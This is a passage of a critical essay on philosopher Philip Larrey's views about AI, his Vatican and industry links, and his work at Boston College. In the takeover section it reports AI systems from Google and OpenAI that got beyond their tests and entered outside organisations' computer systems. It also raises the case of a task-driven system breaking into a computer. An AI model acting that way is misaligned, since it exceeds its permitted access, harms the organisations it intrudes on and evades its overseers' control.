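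Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's developers, did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Simple word associations are enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. If a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody must get "it" repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people talk about repairing roofs much more often than trees. Some of the test material may also have leaked into the models' training data. They had also assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve such pronouns because people use it to do so. Their examples of machines failing at everyday reasoning date from 2022 or earlier and are weak evidence about current systems, but passing the test still does not show that a machine has common sense.

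Larrey had already written that a machine might come to simulate common sense without possessing it, but this distinction also weakens the evidence from the 2015 failures. If success on the trophy question would not have shown that a machine had common sense as he meant it, then failure was not much evidence that it lacked it. The failures showed what the programs of the time could not do, and later programs can do it.

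### The Turing test

The same problem arises with the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Larrey said no computer had passed it, and he rightly gave no weight to the publicity for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenager. He also predicted that a fast enough computer with the right software would one day convince people that it understood.

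That has happened in a study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego. Judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. When the researchers had told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges chose it as the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a May 2026 UC San Diego report on the study, Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models".

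*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish as well. The study used Finland as a hard case because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and Finns are heavy users of AI. It also notes that the earlier passes involved American participants and elaborate instructions to the models, and that other versions of the test have given different results. Even with these caveats, Larrey's statement that no machine had passed no longer holds.

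A machine's performance in conversation can't settle his claim about understanding, however. The man in Searle's room passes the test by design, so a real machine's success can't refute the argument, and its failure couldn't have confirmed it. A person who accepts functionalism and a person who accepts Aquinas could watch the same conversation and still disagree about whether the machine understood it.

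### Who does the thinking?

Larrey ends the chapter by predicting a partnership between people and machines, as the American computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had in 1960. He says the answer to the question in his title is yes if we choose to call the combined intelligence superhuman. But if a human is doing the thinking, the answer is no, however much the machine helps, just as we don't call what we learn from telescopes superhuman.

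The comparison works for a machine that supplies data to a person who interprets it, but much less well for Bostrom's machine that writes the thesis, because that machine also does the interpreting. Larrey's answer also depends on what he means by "thinking". If thinking requires understanding, and machines never understand, the human always does the thinking and the answer is always no. If thinking means solving problems, the answer could be yes even with no human involved, and Larrey writes in his abstract that machines will exceed us in significant ways. He uses both meanings in the chapter, which is probably why it ends with two answers.

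### *Artificial Humanity*

*Artificial Humanity* (2019), also published by IF Press, discusses these questions for general readers, along with others about the will, the soul and transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. Larrey summarised the book in *Artificial Intelligence* on Religion & Liberty Online. He asks what intelligence is, whether machines can learn or mean anything, and whether technology will help people grow in virtue. He is sceptical of films in which machines wipe out humanity, and thinks people naturally fear what they do not fully understand.

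Larrey's main new argument is that an AI system can choose among options but can't decide, because deciding requires a will. This resembles what Stefani had told him about willpower. Larrey says that AI theorists accept the distinction almost unanimously, but the summary names none of them, and the claim is hard to believe. A chess program compares possible moves and plays the one it rates highest, which Larrey would call choosing. One possible difference is that a human player cares about winning and could have walked away from the board. But most philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. For many compatibilists, deciding is acting on one's own reasons and values, so whether a machine can decide depends on whether it could have any. Larrey's argument needs a stronger idea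 of the will than this, which the summary does not provide.

He is also less categorical than in 2017. He says that machines do not "as of yet" convey meanings, and he asks, but does not answer, whether a sufficiently advanced AI could become "ensouled". On the Aristotelian view he sets out in the same summary, a soul is what makes a living thing alive, so a machine would have to be alive to have one.

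## Between the Vatican, the technology companies and Boston College, 2016–2026

In January 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, met Pope Francis at the Vatican with his co-author Jared Cohen. Larrey interviewed both men in Rome before the meeting. Angelus later printed a photograph, credited to the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, of Larrey introducing Schmidt to the pope. The photograph supports Larrey's own account of his part in the visit, but neither source explains who arranged the visit.

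Larrey has since talked with other heads of technology companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and says he brings some of them to Rome to meet the pope. The notes to a 2026 podcast, We Over Me's *AI CEOs seek moral clarity from the Vatican*, list Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Microsoft's Brad Smith among the technology leaders who have visited the Vatican, but do not specify which visits Larrey was involved in.

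Larrey told McLellan (2023), in *AI and the meaning of life*, that people who build chatbots come to priests to ask what consciousness is and what life is for, and that companies such as Microsoft are looking for philosophers and theologians. In *‘Human-Centered AI’*, a June 2023 interview with National Catholic Register, he described his own job as translation. Church thinkers and engineers often do not understand each other's vocabulary, so he tries to put the ideas of Aristotle and Aquinas into words an engineer can use. For example, if Aquinas was right that a human being is a unity of soul and body, a computer copy of the information in someone's brain would not be that person, which matters to anyone investing in such copies.

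### Humanity 2.0

Larrey does much of this work through Humanity 2.0, the non-profit foundation he chairs. Matthew Sanders, a Canadian technology entrepreneur, co-founded it and is its chief executive. The foundation aims to work with the Vatican to identify and remove the main obstacles to human flourishing. According to Crux (2019), Sanders presented its plans at the Vatican's Teutonic College in May 2019 to financiers, philanthropists, physicians, politicians and religious leaders.

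The foundation's interests go beyond AI. In February 2022 Larrey introduced a Humanity 2.0 event at Nasdaq in New York on ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards investors use to judge companies. That November he and Sanders opened a two-day forum at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, inside the Vatican. Humanity 2.0's *2022 Human Flourishing Forum* (2022) lists a first session on whether human flourishing has an established definition. At another forum, according to Humanity 2.0, Larrey spoke on the perils and opportunities of new technology and joined Sanders for a session on getting beyond "doom and boom". He told Boston College that Cardinal Peter Turkson, the academy's chancellor, had been "a true guide and mentor" in this work.

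Several members of the advisory board listed by Humanity 2.0 are current or former executives. Larrey had interviewed one of them, Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis, for *Connected World*. Two others, Carlo D'Asaro Biondo, formerly of Google, and Tae Yoo, formerly of Cisco, appeared on panels with him in 2021. These connections help explain how a professor of logic could gather business leaders at the Vatican. They also mean that some people he might need to criticise come from the same circle as his advisers.

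The foundation gives Larrey no formal say in Vatican policy. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, assigned a new commission to draft policy on AI use. Its members represent seven Vatican bodies, according to *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization* (Shiner, 2026).

### Magisterium AI and the Builders AI Forum

Sanders also runs Longbeard, the company that built Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers questions about Catholic teaching. "Magisterium" is the Church's word for its teaching authority. Larrey was already an adviser when the company introduced the chatbot in 2023. By late 2024, people in more than 150 countries were using it.

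When Boston College asked him about his concerns and the tool's advantages, Larrey said he had always supported it, "as I sit on their advisory board". He said that its developers were talented and knew the risks of letting AI answer questions about doctrine, but he did not name those risks. One obvious risk is that a chatbot can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and someone who doesn't know the doctrine may not notice the error. Larrey was open about his position, but he was still endorsing the tool as an adviser, and his foundation and the company have the same chief executive.

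Sanders has been more specific about the dangers, telling Shiner that he worries about chatbots' false affection, about forgery, and about the Church depending on systems whose owners control their answers. He wants the Vatican to develop a way to measure how faithful AI models are to Church teaching. This would also be a useful check on Magisterium AI, provided Longbeard did not design the test. Shiner's outlet, Crux, discloses that Longbeard sponsored it for many years, so its coverage of Sanders warrants some caution.

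Sanders also founded the Builders AI Forum, an annual meeting on AI in the service of the Church. About 200 people from 160 organisations attended the November 2025 meeting in Rome, according to Boston College's *Builders Artificial Intelligence Forum* (2025). Sanders chose the participants together with David Nazar, a Jesuit who also appears on Humanity 2.0's advisory board.

Larrey moderated a workshop there called "Towards a Catholic Turing Test: Defining and Detecting Consciousness". The title is hard to reconcile with his view that a machine can behave as if it were conscious without being so. The workshop could still have helped to define consciousness. Larrey described its goals modestly, as a contribution to the "initial framing" of the issue.

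### The move to Boston College

Larrey had worked with Boston College well before he moved there. In April 2017, while promoting *Connected World*, he spoke on consecutive days at Harvard Business School, MIT and Boston College's Woods College of Advancing Studies. In September 2018, according to his curriculum vitae, he taught an intensive course in Rome on human and organisational behaviour for a Woods College master's programme.

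Larrey joined the Boston College faculty in January 2024, leaving a tenured full professorship and a deanship in Rome. The university gave no reason for the move when it profiled him that November. He told his interviewer only that it had been a challenge, which he had embraced with enthusiasm, and that he felt at home in a Jesuit setting.

At first he held posts in two parts of Boston College. The 2024 profile describes him as a professor in the Lynch School of Education and Human Development, where he had contributed to the Department of Formative Education, and as an assistant professor of the practice in philosophy. American universities give the title "professor of the practice", usually outside the tenure track, to people they appoint for their teaching and experience. His faculty page now calls him a professor of the practice, without "assistant". That may reflect a promotion, though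 a caption in the 2024 profile had already used the shorter title for his Lynch School post.

The faculty page lists Larrey's courses and research interests together, including figures in analytic philosophy, British and American empiricism, faith and reason, the philosophical implications of AI, and the ethics of emerging technologies. Much of this continues what he taught at the Lateran.

Some journalists have misstated his department. The Catholic Register (2025), a Canadian newspaper, called him a professor of theology and, in its print headline, a "theologian". Gervasini did the same, though Larrey's highest degree in theology is a bachelor's.

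Boston College has since expanded its work on AI, but Larrey does not appear to have a leading part in it. In June 2026 the university announced a new institute for AI and ethics (Bergen, 2026, *BC To Launch New Krantz Institute for AI, Ethics, and Humanity*, in the student newspaper). Two deans are helping to lead it until the university hires an executive director (Boston College, *New Krantz Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Humanity*). The announcement does not mention Larrey. He was also not among the four speakers when the university's Boisi Center discussed the pope and AI on 22 September (Boston College, 2026, *Pope Leo on AI*). Neither absence means much by itself, since more than 30 faculty members teach courses related to AI and the institute is still hiring.

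He seems to have spoken about AI more than he has written about it. His faculty page still lists *Artificial Humanity* (2019) as his most recent book and mentions a recent Chinese edition. The latest articles in his curriculum vitae are from 2021, including one on transhumanism with D. Puleio, but he compiled that list before he left Rome and may have published more since. His views since then are easiest to find in interviews and reports of talks, where he can rarely defend them at length.

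### ChatGPT and student essays

As dean at the Lateran, Larrey refused a colleague's request to ban ChatGPT. He told National Catholic Register that students would use it anyway, so the university should look for ways to use it to improve their understanding. He had expressed a similar view in 2016, when he told Schmidt that he supported Wi-Fi in classrooms and that the professor was to blame if students spent lectures on Facebook.

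He also described having ChatGPT write a five-page essay on the soul in Aquinas, which he found decent but a little superficial. He then asked it for quotations from the *Summa Theologiae*, worked them into the essay with its help, and gave the essay to a professor of medieval philosophy to grade. The professor gave it an A-minus and did not believe a computer could have written it.

This example involves only one essay and one examiner, and Larrey knew the subject well enough to ask for the right passages and judge the results. A student who did not know Aquinas might have finished with the superficial first version, or with quotations he could not check. Larrey says that such work is not plagiarism if the student discloses the machine's part, because the machine creates something new with the student. Disclosure addresses honesty, but not whether the student has learned anything. Larrey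 himself told McLellan in March 2023 that people were becoming lazy and dependent on the software.

### Human flourishing and the profit motive

Larrey's main advice to executives is to ask whether each decision promotes or prevents human flourishing. He admitted to Angelus in 2024 that this "sounds generic". He also praised the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for putting people at the centre of AI from an entirely non-religious point of view, so he does not think executives must be Catholic to follow his advice.

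People can agree to ask whether a technology promotes human flourishing and still disagree about the answer. If a company could extend human life to 300 years, an investor who thinks of death as a disease would say that this obviously promotes flourishing. Larrey welcomes longer lives in general, but warned in 2023 that radical life extension raises questions about the meaning of human existence. At a conference at DePaul University in Chicago in spring 2026, he said that death is a meaningful part of life and that people would lose purpose without it. Choosing between these views requires an account of what a good human life is. Larrey takes his from Aquinas and Christian teaching, but an executive who doesn't share it will get little help from the question alone.

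Larrey has said that the profit motive is his greatest concern. He told Angelus that the market now drives everything in AI and that this seems nearly impossible to overcome, so he urges executives not to make money their only motivation. A year earlier, he had said that the profit motive was too strong for anyone to stop the technology.

Sam Ransbotham, a business professor and one of Larrey's colleagues at Boston College, calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma in the college's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, a set of faculty comments from 2026. His description makes Larrey's remedy look weak. Two companies might both prefer to slow down and test their systems properly. But if one slows down alone, it loses customers to the other, and if its rival slows down, it can gain customers by carrying on. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with a result that neither wanted.

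In a race like this, a priest could persuade one chief executive and still change very little, because the executive might lose the market or his job to someone less scrupulous. Persuasion could do more if it reached all the leading companies at once, or led executives to support rules that also bind their competitors. Larrey's meetings might help with either.

### Fear of a takeover

Larrey told Angelus that the most popular misconception about AI is that machines will take over the world. But he took seriously a biologist friend's point that humans are at the top of the food chain because they are the most intelligent beings on the planet, and that they would be second if they built something more intelligent.

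Larrey bases his reassurance on the claim that AI systems have no will like ours and no desire to destroy us, unless someone programs them to. This argument is incomplete, because a system told to finish a task may break into a computer to get it done, without wanting to harm anybody. Larrey comes close to saying this himself. In the same answer he said that many AI systems are independent of their programmers and "end up doing their own thing", and in 2023 he asked what would happen if software decided on its own to carry out an attack like the 2021 one on the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier.

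He had also asked Hassabis whether AI could go off the rails. Larrey recalled in 2024 that Hassabis said he had built in so many safeguards that no one could misuse the system, and that Altman told him ChatGPT was "completely fenced in". In 2026, however, AI systems from Google and OpenAI got beyond their tests and entered outside organisations' computer systems, according to reports by The Indian Express on Google in September and Reuters on OpenAI in December.

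Larrey added that Hassabis knows nothing is impossible, and that he could not speak for platforms outside the United States. He was recalling private conversations, so Hassabis and Altman may have been more careful than he made them sound. Altman had been less confident with him before. In June 2023, Larrey reported that Altman's greatest concern was that a malevolent force could use OpenAI for evil. In the published interview, Larrey passed on the later assurances without asking what the safeguards were or who had tested them.

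### Simulated feelings and the soul

Larrey still holds, as in his earlier books, that machines only simulate understanding. In 2024 he extended this to reasoning and emotion, telling Angelus that computers can't reason and never will. He suggested finding new words for what machines do, such as "self-understanding (artificial) agency" instead of "consciousness". The term is odd coming from someone who denies that machines understand anything. A new word might discourage people from assuming that a chatbot has feelings, but it can't establish whether the chatbot has them.

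He is more persuasive about AI's effects on people. In 2024 he gave the example of Caryn Marjorie, an online personality whose followers paid to talk to an AI version of her. He said it made $70,000 in a week. At DePaul he said that many students struggle to form relationships and turn to AI instead. He predicted that people will attribute consciousness to machines that seem conscious, and will be more likely to do so as the machines improve. A person can accept all this without accepting his theory of the mind, because even if a chatbot did have feelings, a lonely student might still need friends who can visit him in hospital.

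Larrey has become firmer in his view on whether machines can have souls. In 2019 he left open whether a sufficiently advanced AI could ever have one. According to Gervasini, he said at DePaul that machines have no soul because only God can create one. But this doesn't rule out God giving a soul to a machine, as Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 in reply to a similar argument.

He also opposes the radical wing of transhumanism, which hopes to escape death through nanotechnology or by copying minds onto computers. He and Sanders regularly talk with transhumanists, some of whom are willing to listen. But in September 2025 he said he hoped the movement would "always be a fringe thing".

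### Is he too easy on executives?

Larrey told Angelus that some people, whom he did not name, criticise him for being too easy on Schmidt, Altman and Hassabis. He said he understood the criticism, but that one can either deal with such people or alienate them. He also said it is wrong to dismiss them as not caring about human beings, and that executives would not visit the Vatican if it told them to sell their companies first. He said he had learned this approach from Pope Francis, who says "let's talk" rather than wagging his finger.

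This is a good reply to anyone who wants the Church to shun the industry, but a weaker one to a critic who wants Larrey to ask harder questions. Larrey could question Hassabis's assurance that nothing can go wrong without demanding that he sell his company. Francis was both welcoming and critical. In January 2023 he told an audience that included Microsoft and IBM executives that it was unacceptable to let an algorithm decide someone's life and future.

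Larrey's comments on regulation lend the criticism some support. He called the European Union's AI Act probably the best regulation so far, but said it required users to know exactly how an AI system works, and repeated Altman's complaint that this would set innovation back by years. In fact, the Act mostly requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to document how the riskier systems work. Larrey also suggested that the EU should perhaps have included the people who build these systems when it wrote the law, though OpenAI had lobbied officials over the draft.

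Larrey would like to see worldwide rules, but told Angelus, "I don't think we'll ever get it". A few weeks later he told Boston College that the Church could have a real influence on a global framework. The two answers are compatible if he thinks the Church can shape ideas that governments may never turn into binding rules. He made a similar argument in 2025, saying that the pope's moral voice matters more because the world has no agreed standards.

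### Canada's bishops and *Magnifica Humanitas*

On 23 September 2025 Larrey gave the keynote on AI at the annual assembly of Canada's Catholic bishops in Montreal. Amundson (2025) interviewed him beforehand for *Fear not AI, but educate yourself, priest says*. Larrey said that, if asked, he would advise bishops to help parish priests understand AI, perhaps by holding forums. He said priests he had met in Toronto had no idea how their parishioners were using it.

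He also recalled being asked whether God is happy with AI and answering yes, "because God gave us the capacity to create". The same reasoning could apply to nerve gas, so his answer is incomplete without his other remark in the interview, that the risks are high and people should not be naïve.

In 2025 Larrey gave another lecture in Canada, *Intriguing Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, at St. Francis Xavier University. In June 2026 he returned to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences to open the fourth Business Ethics Summit, part of a series he co-founded. Boston College reports that he told about 70 participants that business ethics rests on the distinction between good and evil, and that without it company policies are reduced to self-interest.

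On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI and human dignity. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour. The pope presented the new encyclical ten days later, alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. *Magnifica Humanitas* warns against replacing human relationships with artificial ones and against trusting AI as a kind of oracle.

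Larrey told Boston College that Catholics now had "a road map" for using and developing AI. He stressed the pope's insistence that AI should keep human beings at the centre and benefit everyone. Michael McCarthy, the dean of Boston College's school of theology and ministry, was struck by "how little there is about AI as such" in the encyclical, which he read as mainly about the common good. If McCarthy is right, calling the encyclical a road map overstates the guidance it gives, because an engineer could learn from it what AI ought to be for but would still have to work out what to build.
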